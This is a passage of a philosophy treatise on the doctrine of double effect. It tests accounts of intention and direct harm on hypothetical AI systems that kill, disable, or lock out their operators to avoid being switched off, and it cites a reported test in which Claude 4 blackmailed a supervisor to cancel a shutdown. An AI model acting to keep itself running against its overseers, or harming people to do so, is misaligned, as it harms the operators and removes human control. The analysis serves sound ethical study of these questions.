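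On this criterion the AI intends the deaths in Killing to disable, and it also intends them in Disabling that also kills if the act is of a kind that normally kills. A delay doesn't matter, because O'Brien and Koons explicitly reject the idea that an essential constituent is one that follows closely in the chain of causes. They therefore disagree with FitzPatrick about the woman with the knife, if a cut like hers normally kills without medical help. But they could say that treatable wounds are not lethal by nature and that the lack of help was an accident of her situation.

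Much therefore depends on what belongs to the nature of an act and what to its circumstances, and their examples are difficult to reconcile. They say that if an enemy always puts schools next to its military bases, the children's deaths are not an essential part of bombing the bases, even if children die in every raid. But they also say that using a powerful bomb on an urban recruiting centre means intending to kill civilians, because such centres normally stand among them. Power grids normally serve hospitals, so the AI in Shared supply might intend the patients' deaths by the reasoning about recruiting centres, but would not by the reasoning about schools.

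The theory also relies on the human form of life and on established social practices, such as medicine and soldiering, to settle what is normal. It would apply fairly easily to an AI that used an ordinary weapon. But an AI that found a new way to disable people would be acting outside any practice, and nobody would yet have normal knowledge of what its act did. O'Brien and Koons could fall back on a second principle, that an agent intends any result it knows must follow, by the laws of nature, from what it aims at in itself. This principle would cover new methods only if they were certain to kill.

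### Closeness without a formula

Delaney doubts that anyone can replace closeness with something more precise, but thinks we need the concept anyway. His principle of intention consolidation applies when two effects feel too tightly bound together for a rational agent to separate them. We can then say either that the agent has one complex intention covering both effects, or that the agent has two intentions and can't have the first without the second. In his version of the cave case, two safe-crackers dismember a man who is blocking their air supply. Delaney thinks they intend to kill him under either description.

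Delaney accepts this idea only with reservations, because the notion of closeness is vague and both descriptions strain ordinary language. On the first, a death that is no use to anyone becomes part of a means. On the second, which he prefers, agents intend the death as an end although they don't want it. If we described an AI in the second way, we couldn't distinguish one that kills for the sake of killing from one that kills to stay switched on. Chyrowicz reports that Nelkin and Rickless find Delaney's principle as imprecise as Bennett's test of inconceivability, which Delaney had criticised for giving no guidance in new cases.

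Delaney does offer a more definite idea about targets. Tuna fishermen find their catch by following the dolphins that swim above it, and they cast their nets over the dolphins. Delaney thinks they arguably intend to catch and kill the dolphins, though they would much rather not. He contrasts this with ordinary strategic bombing, where the civilians merely happen to be nearby. The AI directs its act at the operators in both *Killing to disable* and *Disabling that also kills*, so on this view their deaths would probably count as intended, while the hospital patients' deaths would not. Delaney admits that reasonable people can disagree about the fishermen, and they could likewise disagree about *Disabling that also kills*.

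Alison Hills (2007) defends the common-sense verdict on the cave by asking what the cavers are likely to have planned. As Chyrowicz explains, Hills accepts that someone could have a thin plan, which contains only an end and the means it strictly requires. But most people have thicker plans. If the man survived the blast, he would be in a terrible state, and most people would prefer to make sure that he died. The cavers therefore probably intend his death, out of mercy. Nelkin and Rickless point out that this creates a paradox for craniotomy, because the less callous a doctor is, the more reason the doctor has to intend the child's death.

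The paradox is sharper for an AI. Hills relies on how most people would behave, but an AI with no concern for suffering would have no merciful reason to make sure that anyone died. It would keep the thin plan, so the more indifferent system would be the one that did not intend to kill. Her other reason for a thicker plan applies better to an AI. A terror bomber who has no better way to make civilians look dead than killing them has reason to adopt killing as his means, and an AI might do the same if killing were the most reliable way to stop its operators. This reason would apply in Killing to disable but not in Disabling that also kills, where disabling the operators is enough to stop them.

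### When the means is already a serious harm

Perhaps nobody needs to show that the agent intends death. T. A. Cavanaugh (2006) avoids calling a craniotomy a killing. He argues that the surgeon intends to crush the child's skull, because the surgeon chooses instruments and plans each step in order to crush it. On his account, when we intend something, we have to work out how to do it, and the intention guides what we do. Neither is true when we merely predict it. Crushing a child's skull is a grave injury, and intending a grave injury to an innocent person is enough for the doctrine to condemn the act. David Černý similarly treats the operation as a forbidden mutilation and concludes that closeness is something of a pseudo-problem.

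Nelkin and Rickless object that Cavanaugh describes the intention to crush the skull in great detail but doesn't explain why the surgeon can't have it without also intending to kill. According to Chyrowicz, Stuchlik defends Cavanaugh's position in his reply to Nelkin and Rickless, *The Closeness Problem for Double Effect* (2017). In *The Closeness Problem*, a chapter of his book *Intention and Wrongdoing* (2021), Stuchlik argues that the doctrine doesn't need a criterion, which would answer all such objections at once. If he is right, the failures of Bennett's, Delaney's and Hills's proposals barely weaken the doctrine, because it never depended on those proposals.

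Ralph Wedgwood (2011) gives a more general account of which intended effects are bad enough. As Chyrowicz presents it, a state of affairs is bad if it turns out badly in the case at hand and a person of good character, judging by how such things usually turn out, would take it as bad news. A trolley hitting a man is bad in this sense, but a trolley changing tracks is not, even when someone is standing on the new track, because changes of track usually harm no one. Wedgwood can therefore say that the cavers have a bad intention because they intend to blow a man's body apart, and he need not decide whether they also intend his death.

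Nelkin and Rickless reply that the result depends on what the news includes. If the report that the trolley changed course also mentions the workman stuck on the new track, a good person would take that as bad news too. Wedgwood needs some principle for leaving the workman out, and the most natural one is that he plays no part in the driver's plan. But whether he plays a part depends on how narrowly an agent can plan, which is already in dispute.

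In both Killing to disable and Disabling that also kills, the AI intends to disable people, which will usually mean injuring them badly. Cavanaugh and Wedgwood could condemn the intention for that reason alone. On their approach, however, the AI intends a serious harm but not necessarily a death. If the AI instead put people into a sleep that was otherwise harmless but certain to kill them a week later, the intended harm would be slight, and the case against the intention would depend on whether the AI also intended the deaths.

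Lee (2025), in *Will the Real Closeness Problem Please Stand Up?*, argues that the strongest form of the closeness problem may be a dilemma combining two existing formulations, and that nobody has yet solved it. Chyrowicz suspects that the well-known cases differ too much for one principle to cover them all. She suggests judging at least some of them individually, as Aquinas did with self-defence.

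### McMahan's consistency argument

Critics can also use self-defence to test whether people apply a criterion evenly. McMahan worries that if an argument shows that killing is the terror bomber's means, it would also show that the defender with the flame-thrower intends to kill. He has the same worry about the argument from closeness. If killing civilians is so close to making them look dead that it counts as intended, killing an attacker may be just as close to incapacitating him. McMahan thinks the defender need not intend to kill, so he concludes that neither argument is likely to show that the bomber must.

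One could answer by distinguishing the two cases. FitzPatrick's criterion does this when the attacker is disabled first and dies later, as with the woman who uses a knife, but not when his death is what stops him.

The alternative is to accept that a defender intends to kill when only her attacker's death will stop him, and to justify the killing on other grounds. The attacker is trying to kill her, and he may have lost his usual right not to be killed. This seems to be common sense about many real cases of self-defence, but it conflicts with Aquinas's view that private people may not intend an attacker's death.

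Whichever answer one prefers has to apply to the AI as well. If the defender need not intend her attacker's death even when only the death stops the attacker, then the AI need not intend the deaths in Killing to disable. If the woman with the knife merely foresees her attacker's death, then the AI merely foresees the deaths in Disabling that also kills. These comparisons concern only what is intended, not whether the killings are justified.

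Whether the AI had a nonlethal option may still be evidence of what it intended. On Chyrowicz's reading of Aquinas, a defender who knowingly uses more force than she needs shows that she is aiming to kill the attacker. An AI that killed its operators when it could have changed a password instead would raise the same suspicion. This would not prove that it aimed at their deaths, since it might have been indifferent between the two options.

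### Is being stopped for good the same as being dead?

The argument so far has assumed that stopping people and killing them are two separate things, which may or may not be closely connected. But if the AI needs to stop its operators permanently and completely, the two seem much closer, and one might think they are the same thing.

There is still a gap between being permanently unable to interfere and being dead. Death makes a person permanently unable to interfere, but so would an irreversible coma, or a comfortable life somewhere with no access to the AI. The word "completely" can also mislead, because the AI only needs people to be completely unable to interfere with it, not unable to do, feel or think anything at all. Bennett's union is a poor guide here. A union exists to act, so there is little difference between putting one out of action forever and destroying it, whereas a person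 who can never again reach a switch may still have a life worth living.

Finnis imagines a man who kills himself and claims to want only a long peace and quiet. His aim is closer to death than the AI's is, because he wants all experience to stop, while the AI wants only interference to stop. If he gave up the hope of waking and wanted the quiet to last forever, it would be hard to say what he wanted apart from being dead.

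Permanent incapacitation as a general kind of state therefore only resembles death, but a particular case of it can be a death. In Killing to disable, only being dead keeps the operators from the switch, so their being permanently stopped consists in their being dead. The harm here constitutes what the agent aims at, which is the reverse of FitzPatrick's examples. But the AI produced no state separate from the deaths, and that is a good reason to count them as intended.

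Permanence matters more in Disabling that also kills. An agent needs a closed-ended means only until a certain moment, and an open-ended means for as long as its goal lasts. The woman with the knife needs her attacker distracted only until she gets away, and FitzPatrick stresses that he dies after she has achieved her goal. An AI with a long-term project would not have achieved its goal when its operators died, and from then on they would be unable to interfere because they were dead.

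Whether the AI relies on the operators' deaths depends on what would have happened if they had survived. If they would have stayed disabled for life, their deaths add nothing to the plan, and the case for calling them a side effect is strong. But if the disability would have worn off within a week, their deaths keep them away from the switch after that. If the AI chose the act because its effects would last, and knew that only death would make them last, then death is one of its means, even though the disability stopped the operators first.

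## The view that deliberately affecting people in a harmful way is enough

Both of the views so far depend on whether the AI intends the deaths, and it is hard to say which effects of an action are intended. The philosopher Warren Quinn (1989), in *Actions, intentions, and consequences*, thought that the doctrine didn't need to settle this. On his version, what matters is whether an agent intends to do something to people that will harm them, even if it doesn't intend the harm.

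Pruss (2020) compares intentions to arrows and the things it is wrong to intend to a target. Foot, Delaney and William FitzPatrick broadened the arrows, so that an intention to blast a man out of a cave would also count as an intention to kill him. Quinn keeps the strict reading's narrow account of what a person intends, but enlarges the target by counting more things as wrong to intend.

### Direct and indirect agency

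Quinn calls agency direct when an agent deliberately involves people in something because their involvement would further its purpose, and that involvement at least partly causes the harm they suffer. Agency is indirect when the agent intends no such involvement for the victims, or when the involvement it intends does not contribute to their harm. Quinn holds that, other things being equal, direct harm needs a stronger justification than an equally bad indirect harm. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes, he would still permit direct harm for a large enough benefit.

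The terror bomber who needs the civilians only to look dead shows the advantage of this approach. Quinn can accept the bomber's claim that he didn't intend anyone to die. The bomber still intended his bombs to hit these people, because that would frighten their government, and the bombs killed them. In the same way, the cavers intended to blast the man out of the passage, and the blast killed him. Quinn's view doesn't require us to say how close the blast is to the death. Foot's tram driver, by contrast, doesn't intend to do anything to the man on the other track.

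Withholding help can also be a form of direct agency. In one of Quinn's pairs of cases, doctors can't treat everyone with a new and deadly disease. They might treat the patients who are easiest to cure, or they might leave the stubborn cases untreated in order to study the disease. Some patients go untreated either way, but their lack of treatment serves a purpose only in the experiment.

This view treats Killing to disable and Disabling that also kills alike. In both, the AI does something to the operators to keep them from the switch, and they die as a result. It doesn't matter whether they die at once or a week later, a difference that was awkward for FitzPatrick's account.

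### Jack and Sam

Fischer and colleagues think that Quinn's definition covers people it shouldn't. In their example, Jack wants to ask Mary for a date in the library, but Sam is sitting there and Jack would feel awkward. So he makes up a story about music at the coffeehouse, which he knows Sam enjoys. Sam drives off, and a drunk driver hits and kills him.

This too is a case of removing an obstacle. Jack wanted Sam out of the library much as the AI wants its operators away from the switch, and he would have preferred to find it empty. Every part of Quinn's definition seems to fit, since Jack deliberately sent Sam away, Sam's leaving served Jack's purpose, and Sam died on the way. Quinn applies the doctrine only where the agent also violates one of the victim's rights, but Jack's lie violates Sam's right not to be deceived. Yet Jack told a small lie and had bad luck, and nobody would judge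 him as they judge the terror bomber.

One could tighten the definition by requiring the harm to come from the same aspect of the victim's involvement that served the agent. Jack needed Sam to be away from the library, but it was the drive to the coffeehouse that killed Sam, and Jack could have got him out of the library in many other ways. Under the tighter definition, Jack's agency is therefore indirect, which is the right result.

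The same reasoning also clears the terror bomber. The civilians' looking dead served his purpose, and they died only because he used bombs to make them look dead. Replying, much as Delaney does to Bennett, that the harm came from the bomber's chosen means doesn't separate the two cases, because driving to the coffeehouse was also Jack's chosen way of getting Sam out. Fischer and colleagues conclude that the loose reading doesn't require a close enough connection and the tight reading requires one that is too close. Quinn therefore needs a measure of closeness after all.

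A better repair is to require that the agent foresee the harm, which Quinn probably took for granted. Jack's act then no longer counts as direct agency, but Fischer and colleagues change the story. Jack now knows that drunk drivers are racing nearby and expects one of them to kill Sam, and he sends Sam out anyway. Quinn must classify this as direct agency. Fischer and colleagues consider it a paradigm of indirect agency, with the same structure as bombing a factory near civilians, though they don't say it is permissible.

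This second version matters a great deal because it has the structure of Disabling that also kills. Jack gets someone out of the way by a method he expects to be fatal, though the death is of no use to him. The comparison with the factory seems weaker here than Fischer and colleagues suppose. The factory's neighbours are already there, and the bomber does nothing to them to further his plan, whereas Jack puts Sam on the dangerous road to further his. We can agree that Jack doesn't aim at Sam's death and still think he has done something to Sam that the bomber has not done to the neighbours.

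Their objection that Quinn's definition of direct agency is too narrow is stronger. Bill hates Sam and drives to the coffeehouse to run him over, in case the drunk drivers miss him. Sam notices Bill's flashy car, swerves onto a railway line, and is killed by a train. What Bill intended for Sam never happened, so it can't have caused Sam's death, and Bill's agency is indirect under Quinn's definition. The definition also makes a terror bomber who aims at a school but hits a hospital by mistake look better than one who hits his target. Both problems arise because the definition depends on what happened to the victim rather than on what the agent set out to do.

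### Wealthy Uncle and Jury Duty

McMahan regards Quinn's proposal as the most promising version of the doctrine and presents his own as a friendly revision. His main counterexample is a pair of cases. In Wealthy Uncle 1, someone asks their rich uncle to run out in the rain and roll up the car windows, ignoring a one-in-a-million chance that lightning will strike him. Lightning strikes and kills him. In Wealthy Uncle 2, the heir wants the uncle's money and sends him out hoping that lightning will strike him, because this is a safe thing to try. Lightning strikes the uncle in this case too.

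The doctrine should count against the second heir's act but not the first's, yet Quinn's original definition treats both as direct. Restricting the doctrine to acts that violate a right doesn't help, because asking an uncle to roll up some windows violates none of his rights, so the doctrine then applies to neither heir. Quinn also can't say that only the greedy heir violates a right, because in his view intention strengthens the objection to violating an existing right but does not create a right by itself.

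McMahan's Jury Duty case illustrates Quinn's reason for the restriction. An official who summons a juror deliberately affects that person and restricts their liberty, but nobody thinks double effect should condemn this. The restriction prevents the doctrine from condemning jury service, but it also prevents it from condemning the greedy heir.

The restriction also fails to cover some people who withhold help. McMahan imagines a passer-by who could save an accident victim with first aid. Helping him carries a one-in-ten-thousand chance of catching a fatal disease, but this doesn't deter her. Then she sees that he carries a donor card. Two of her friends need organs, so she only calls an ambulance, which will keep him alive just long enough for the transplants. If he has no right to her help, Quinn can't distinguish her from someone who holds back for fear of the disease. Quinn could reply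 that every innocent person in need has a right to aid. McMahan answers that this would erase the difference between having a right and having an interest, which the restriction depended on to exempt Jury Duty.

### McMahan's three clauses

McMahan therefore drops the restriction and writes the link to harm into the definition. An act is "potentially harmful direct agency" if the agent intends it to affect a person, or to involve that person in the agent's plans, and if the agent strictly intends at least one effect on the person that fits one of these clauses:

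1. Bad in itself: the effect is bad for the person, or is a harm, just as the agent intends it.
2. Bad under another description: the effect is no harm under the description the agent has in mind, but the agent believes that some other true description of it is a description of a harm.
3. Sufficient for harm: the effect is no harm under the description the agent has in mind, but the agent believes that in the circumstances it is enough to cause the person significant harm, or a high probability of such harm.

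An agent who meets the second or third clause knows that affecting the person in one way necessarily means affecting them in the other. The necessity is logical when there is one effect with two descriptions, and causal when one effect leads to another. McMahan thinks intending the effect is then morally equivalent to intending the harm. He doesn't claim that the agent really intends the harm, so he can keep the strict reading of intention.

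The clauses sort most of the cases correctly. The terror bomber strictly intends his bombs to land on people and believes that this is enough to kill or injure them. The greedy heir intends to expose the uncle to a risk of death, which McMahan counts as bad in itself. The other heir intends only that the uncle go outside, which is enough to cause a tiny risk but not a high one. In the original story, Jack doesn't know that Sam is in danger, so his intention meets none of the clauses, but it meets the third once he knows about the race. Bill and the bomber who missed the school also count as direct agents, because the definition covers what agents intend even if they fail.

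Summoning a juror is still direct agency. McMahan accepts this and adds that some factors, which he calls nullifiers, cancel the normal significance of the intention. One is duty, since it isn't wrong to intend that people do what they ought to do, even if doing it burdens them. Another is consent, which may explain why players in a game can deliberately set each other back. The third is that the victim is not morally innocent. The defender with the flame-thrower believes that incapacitating her attacker will kill him, so she engages in direct agency, but his guilt cancels the special objection to direct agency, and it no longer matters whether she intended only to incapacitate him. McMahan admits that killing a morally innocent attacker remains puzzling on this account.

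Consent also explains why a soldier may throw himself on a grenade. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites Shelly Kagan's point that if someone else shoved the soldier onto it, we would certainly say that this person intended the harm. On Quinn's view, the soldier who jumps involves himself just as directly, so something other than double effect must explain why he may do it. McMahan's nullifier applies here because the soldier who jumps has consented, whereas the soldier who is pushed has not.

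None of the nullifiers applies in the operators case. The operators have no duty to let the AI disable them, and switching off a machine in their charge is not an offence that would make them fair targets. They might have consented to a lock-out, for example by asking the AI to keep everyone out until an experiment ended, but nothing in the case suggests that they did.

### The operators case under the three clauses

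In Killing to disable, the AI intends to affect the operators, so the first condition is met. If it chose their deaths as its means, as in the more plausible version of the strict reading, the effect it intends is bad in itself, which is enough. If it intends only that they be unable to press the switch, the effect is not a harm under that description. But if their being unable to press the switch consists in their being dead, and the AI knows this, it intends an effect that is bad under another description.

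If the inability and the death are two separate effects, the inability can't satisfy the clause about sufficient causes, because the death causes the inability and not the other way round. But McMahan can point out that the AI also intends an earlier effect, that its act reach the operators, and believes this is enough to kill them. This effect corresponds to the bombs landing on the civilians. So the harm counts as direct whichever way we divide the effects. This is an advantage over FitzPatrick's and Pruss's accounts, which depend on dividing the effects correctly.

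In the case Disabling that also kills, the AI again intends to affect the operators. If it means to injure them, the injury is bad in itself. If it thinks of the injury only as a loss of function, the injury is still bad under another description. The later death falls under the third clause if the AI knows that disabling the operators will kill them.

The act might instead have two unconnected effects, one that disables the operators and one that kills them. Their being disabled is then not enough to cause their deaths, and we again have to find an earlier effect that the AI intends. Quinn made a similar move with David Lewis's bomber, who needs the enemy leaders only to see an explosion over a city. According to Quinn, this bomber still intends to explode bombs over the inhabitants and so involves them in something. Fischer and colleagues reply with a bomber whose plane, on its final approach,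 creates an optical illusion that convinces the leaders, while the bombs drop automatically and can't be stopped. This bomber needs nothing to happen to the inhabitants, so Quinn would have to call his agency indirect, though it hardly seems better than the first bomber's. The view applies more easily to the AI in Disabling that also kills, because its plan requires something to reach the operators.

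In Shared supply, the AI intends the switch to do nothing when the operators press it, which affects them but doesn't hurt them. It doesn't intend to affect the hospital patients at all, so the first condition isn't met, and their deaths are indirect even if they are certain. The answer would change if the AI had counted on the blackout at the hospital to draw the operators away.

In Lock-out, the AI intends the operators to lose access and nobody else to have any. It is debatable whether losing control of a machine is bad in itself, but McMahan counts the restriction of a juror's liberty as a harm, so he could presumably count this as a mild one. Whether the lock-out involves any worse harm depends on what the AI expects to do once nobody can stop it. If it expects everyone to be fine, the third clause doesn't apply. If it expects to build over people's homes, it has deliberately taken away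 those people's control and believes this will lead to their deaths. McMahan doesn't say whether an effect is "sufficient" for a harm when the same agent must make a further choice before the harm occurs. If it is, deaths in Expansion that look like side effects on every view so far would count as direct harms whenever the AI had locked people out first.

### Plans that leave people out

Each of these steps assumes that the AI intends to affect people. Pruss (2020), in *Quinn, Double Effect and closeness*, argues that an agent who harms people need not intend to affect them. A callous surgeon could intend only to rearrange some molecules so that he can remove them from the womb. He knows that they make up a fetus, but this is irrelevant to his plan, and he would do the same if the fetus had already died. The cavers could likewise intend only to disperse a cloud of molecules. Quinn could reply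 that anyone who intends to move molecules, knowing that they make up a person, intends to affect that person. Pruss thinks this principle is false, and that if it were true, FitzPatrick's account would have solved the problem on its own.

This objection threatens McMahan's version too, because his opening condition also requires an intention to affect a person. It is less damaging in the operators case than in the cave case, where a boulder the same shape as the stuck person would call for the same dynamite. The operators' decision is the threat to the AI, and it is hard to plan against a decision without considering the person who makes it. An AI might still do so if it represented only a signal arriving at the switch and intended only that no signal arrive.

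A commenter on Pruss's post proposes that a killing can be wrongful even if the agent doesn't intend to affect a person. It is enough that the agent chooses to change matter it knows is an innocent person's body, in a way it knows is lethal. Pruss's counterexample is a stranger who is attacking the agent's family because of an honest mistake, and who is so fragile that any blow would kill him. The only gentle way to stop him is to push his gun arm aside, and even that will be fatal. The commenter then exempts actions that would not normally harm a healthy person, and Pruss thinks this may be the most promising approach. The revised view would count both Killing to disable and Disabling that also kills as wrongful if the AI used methods that would kill anyone, even if it represented its victims only thinly. But it makes the verdict depend on what the AI knew and did rather than on its plan.

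### How likely does the harm have to be?

McMahan's third clause covers effects that the agent believes will cause "a high probability" of significant harm, but he gives no figure for that probability. Suppose the AI can put its operators into a painless sleep that keeps them from the switch and usually wears off without injury. Any serious objection must then depend on the chance that the sleep kills them.

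If the AI puts that chance at one in a million, the case matches Wealthy Uncle 1, and the risk of death doesn't make the act direct agency of the kind McMahan condemns. If it puts the chance at 99%, the clause clearly applies. At 10%, the doctrine doesn't settle whether it applies. A 10% chance is not a high probability in ordinary speech, but exposing colleagues to it for the sake of a project is not far from making them play Russian roulette, where the chance is one in six.

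The clause concerns the risk to a particular person, and McMahan's definition leaves open whether to add up the risks when the AI affects many people. If the AI does this to ten operators and each independently has a 10% chance of dying, the chance that at least one dies is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%. If it does the same to a million people at one in a million each, the chance of at least one death is about 63%. The AI would then expect to kill somebody without believing that any particular person was likely to die.

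It would be more natural to let the objection grow with the probability. A one-in-a-million risk would then raise almost no objection, which fits Wealthy Uncle 1, and there would be no sharp change at any particular percentage. This seems a sensible repair for judging how wrong an act is, but it is less useful for sorting harms into kinds, because a death from a 10% risk would be a direct harm only to some degree.

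The threshold matters only when the AI foresees the risk without intending it. The greedy heir intends the risk, so his act is wrong under the first clause even if the risk is one in a million. The same would be true of an AI that put its operators to sleep partly because some might never wake up. So below the threshold, we still have to ask what the agent strictly intends, which is the question Quinn hoped to avoid.

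The threshold also applies to the AI's own estimate of the risk, not the true risk. An AI that wrongly believed the sleep was fatal would satisfy the clause even if everyone woke up. An AI that never considered the danger would not satisfy it, although its carelessness might kill just as many people.

### Are the victims treated as available?

A doctrine that sorts cases well still needs a reason why direct harm should be harder to justify. Quinn gives a broadly Kantian reason, based on respect for people as more than means. He thinks that direct agency adds to the harm a morally offensive presumption that "the victim is available for one's purposes". If serving someone's goal would take away people's lives, freedom or anything else that their rights protect, they should normally serve it only voluntarily.

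Fischer and colleagues object that the victims in the indirect cases, such as the factory's neighbours, didn't consent any more than the terror bomber's victims did. They imagine a bomb in a library next to some valuable books. In one version, we send Mary to fetch the box that holds the bomb, without telling her what is in it, and it kills her once she has carried it away from the books. In another, we carry the bomb across the room ourselves, leave it on the table where she is working, and run, and it kills her there. Quinn must say that only the first is direct, but the two seem equally hard to justify. Part of what is wrong with the second even seems to be that her death serves no purpose.

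This is a good objection to the claim that using people is the only way to disrespect them, but Quinn need not make that claim. The objection less clearly refutes his comparison. Saving books comes nowhere near justifying a death by either method, so any difference between the methods is hard to notice. If the bomb threatened a hundred people instead, many would feel that moving it towards Mary resembles steering the tram, and that tricking her into carrying it is worse. Likewise, the deaths of the hospital patients in Shared supply may seem as bad as the operators' because no project of the AI's could justify either.

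Reibetanz (1998), in *A Problem for the Doctrine of Double Effect*, makes a different objection to the rationale. If an act is wrong because the agent regards people as existing for the agent's purposes, any act that depends on this attitude should be wrong. Reibetanz describes a surgeon who would happily cut up one patient to save five, but refrains only because he wants a promotion and a senior colleague believes in double effect. His attitude to people helps explain why he refrains, so the rationale implies that he was wrong to leave the patient alone. Reibetanz concludes that the attitude is a bad test of which acts are wrong, though it may be a good test of character.

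Reibetanz also considers a reading on which the wrong lies in how people are treated, not in the agent's attitude towards them. On this reading, it is wrong to involve people in one's purposes without giving them a chance to consent. This does not condemn the surgeon, but Reibetanz thinks it would also forbid benefiting people as a means without asking them. Quinn's principle about voluntary service seems to avoid this objection, because it applies only when people lose something their rights protect by serving the goal.

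Kershnar and Kelly argue that if people have stringent rights, double effect is false or unimportant for deciding which acts are permissible, though an agent's intentions may still affect how blameworthy it is. Moschella (2023), in *Contextualizing, Clarifying, and Defending the Doctrine of Double Effect*, defends the doctrine against them. Her rationale is different, that what people choose shapes their character in a way that the side effects they accept do not. But she keeps the strict reading of intention, and her rationale gives no reason to extend the doctrine, as Quinn does, to agents who intend to affect people but not to harm them.

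The rationale fits the removal of obstacles least well. Fischer and colleagues observe that Jack need not be using Sam when he sends him away, particularly if he explains why, and yet Jack's agency is direct. In *Distinguishing between three versions of The Doctrine of Double Effect hypothesis*, Simon Fitzpatrick (2014; not the FitzPatrick of the previous section) argues that something like Quinn's version best fits the data on how people judge cases such as pushing a man in front of a trolley. He restates it as a question of whether the agent's goal causally requires the victim's involvement, given the situation. The plan to stop the trolley with a man's body fails whether he is left alone or was never there. The AI's plan also fails if it leaves the operators alone, but it would have succeeded without harming anyone if they had never been there. The AI therefore disables the operators for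 a purpose without making use of them, and Quinn himself distinguished eliminating people from exploiting them.

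## The view that removing an obstacle is a distinct kind of harm

Quinn distinguished two kinds of harmful direct agency. One "benefits from the presence of the victim", as when a terror bomber needs civilians to bomb. The other "aims to remove an obstacle or difficulty that the victim presents", as the AI does in Killing to disable. Philosophers now call the first kind of harm exploitative, or opportunistic, and the second eliminative.

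Quinn suggested that we might well find it harder to justify fatally exploiting people than killing them to remove an obstacle. This fits his objection to direct harm, which is that it treats its victims as available for the agent's purposes. The bomber has a use for the civilians, while the AI has no use for its operators.

McMahan (2018) points out in *Nonresponsible Killers* that eliminative killing, in which an agent kills someone for being in the way, is still killing as a means, even though it does not use the victim. Someone who accepts Quinn's division can therefore agree that the AI harms its operators directly, but hold that it does so in the less serious of two ways.

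The usual test is to imagine that the victim had never been there. By this test, Killing to disable, Disabling that also kills and Lock-out are all eliminative. But an AI with the same goal could also exploit people. It might keep one operator alive because a lock needs her fingerprint, or threaten to kill her unless her colleagues leave the switch alone. Without her, it could not open the lock or make the threat. The blackmail in Anthropic's test of Claude 4 mixed elimination and exploitation, because the supervisor was the source of the shutdown threat but also had to be there to cancel the shutdown for the plan to work.

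### The hiker on the bridge

A pair of McMahan's cases shows how little may separate eliminating someone from killing them as a side effect. A man fleeing a murderer must cross a narrow, wobbly public bridge on which a hiker is standing. If he shakes the bridge to tip her off, he kills her eliminatively. If he simply runs across, foreseeing that his steps will shake her off, her death is a side effect. Her fall is the same either way, but if she keeps her grip, the man shaking the bridge must shake harder, while the man running across would leap over her.

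The philosopher Helen Frowe, whose work McMahan is answering, counts the hiker as an indirect threat, meaning someone who endangers the victim but is not going to kill him. A direct threat is someone who will kill him unless stopped. Most people would call the hiker a bystander, but Frowe defines that word more narrowly. Her bystanders do not endanger the victim or limit what he may do in defence, though harming them would help him, so anyone who kills a bystander in self-defence is exploiting them.

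If the runner can jump over the hiker, she is what Gerhard Øverland calls a moral obstacle. Her presence gives him a moral reason not to cross but does not physically block him. In Frowe's terms, even children who live beside a military target count as threats to the people the bombing would protect. McMahan notes that this conflicts with the ordinary use of "threat", but he thinks the choice of word makes no substantive moral difference.

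Jonathan Quong classifies the hiker case differently again, as an exploitative killing, because on his view someone who pushes an obstructor aside uses space that the obstructor is entitled to occupy. He thinks it is wrong to harm people in pursuit of a goal if this involves using their bodies, or anything else to which they have a prior claim, unless they have consented or have a duty to bear the harm. To apply this principle, he asks whether the act could succeed if neither the victim nor the victim's property were there.

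On Quong's principle, the AI in Expansion harms the residents by using what is theirs, because it builds on land to which they have a claim and could not carry out its plan without that land. Every view so far has treated their deaths as side effects, at least when no lock-out came first and the building work did not kill them directly. Quong's result matches a common feeling that an AI that takes people's land is exploiting them, even if empty land would have served its plan just as well. The AI in Killing to disable might also harm the operators by using what is theirs, if they own the computers on which it runs.

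The result depends on the principle, though, and Frowe and Michael Otsuka both reject Quong's claim about space. *The Scope of the Means Principle* (2021) challenges his idea that we can first settle what rights people have and then use those rights to decide who has been wrongly used. In one of its cases, Billy is sliding on ice into the path of a runaway trolley. Sarah could easily catch him, but she lets the trolley hit and paralyse him because his body will slow it and save five others from the same injury. This seems to be a clear case of using someone. Quong, however, counts a failure to rescue as wrongful use only if the victim had an independent right to be rescued. The paper argues that Billy has no such right, since Sarah could permissibly have left him to save five people from a separate trolley.

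The case also shows that an agent can exploit people by doing nothing, and McMahan thinks an agent can eliminate people by doing nothing too. Suppose an AI notices a fire near its operators and does not raise the alarm. It lets them die eliminatively if it keeps quiet because they would otherwise switch it off, and exploitatively if it does so because the inquiry into their deaths will delay a shutdown that other people have planned.

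### Four ways to kill a human shield

McMahan adapts a more exact set of cases from Amir Saemi and Philip Atkins. Murderer is about to kill Victim, who can save himself only by killing an innocent person, Shield.

| Case | What Victim does | How Shield's death fits his plan |
|---|---|---|
| Shield Behind | He shoots Murderer, and the bullet passes through and kills Shield. | A side effect that comes after his means has worked |
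| Shield in Front | He shoots Murderer through Shield's body. | A side effect that comes before his means has worked |
| Obstructor | His gun is too weak for that, so he shoots Shield out of the way and then shoots Murderer. | An eliminative means |
| Literal Shield | He has only a knife, so he kills Shield and hides behind her body. | An exploitative means |

Shield in Front is the least obvious of the four cases. The bullet passes through Shield before it reaches Murderer, so her death comes earlier in the chain of events that saves Victim. Yet hitting her does not help Victim, who would fire the same shot if she were not there. McMahan calls her death an "upstream" side effect and the death in Shield Behind a "downstream" one. In Obstructor, by contrast, Victim fires a separate shot that he would have no reason to fire if the person in his way were elsewhere.

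He thinks each killing is harder to justify than the one above it in the table. He assumes without argument that upstream side effects are worse than downstream ones, and Saemi and Atkins deny that the difference matters. He thinks a neutral third party may not shoot even in Shield Behind, because saving one person does not justify killing another.

Shared supply can take all four forms with small changes. As described, it is closest to Shield Behind, since the patients die after the switch has lost power. If the AI could reach the switch's line only by first shutting down the part of the grid that feeds the hospital, the patients would lose power before the switch did, as in Shield in Front. If hospital engineers were about to restore the line and the AI killed them to prevent it, the engineers would be in Shield's position in Obstructor. If the AI moved itself onto the hospital's computers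 to deter people from cutting the power, it would be using the patients as cover.

In Disabling that also kills, as in the shield cases, the deaths are a later effect, but the people killed are the same people the AI targeted. In the shield cases they are different people, so those cases can't settle whether the operators' deaths belong with the disabling that the AI intended or with the deaths of people who happened to be standing behind the target. Quinn's division doesn't settle this either. A developer can remove her neighbours by buying their houses, so removing people need not harm them, and when it does, we still face the closeness problem of whether the harm was part of the removal.

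### Who is an obstacle to an AI?

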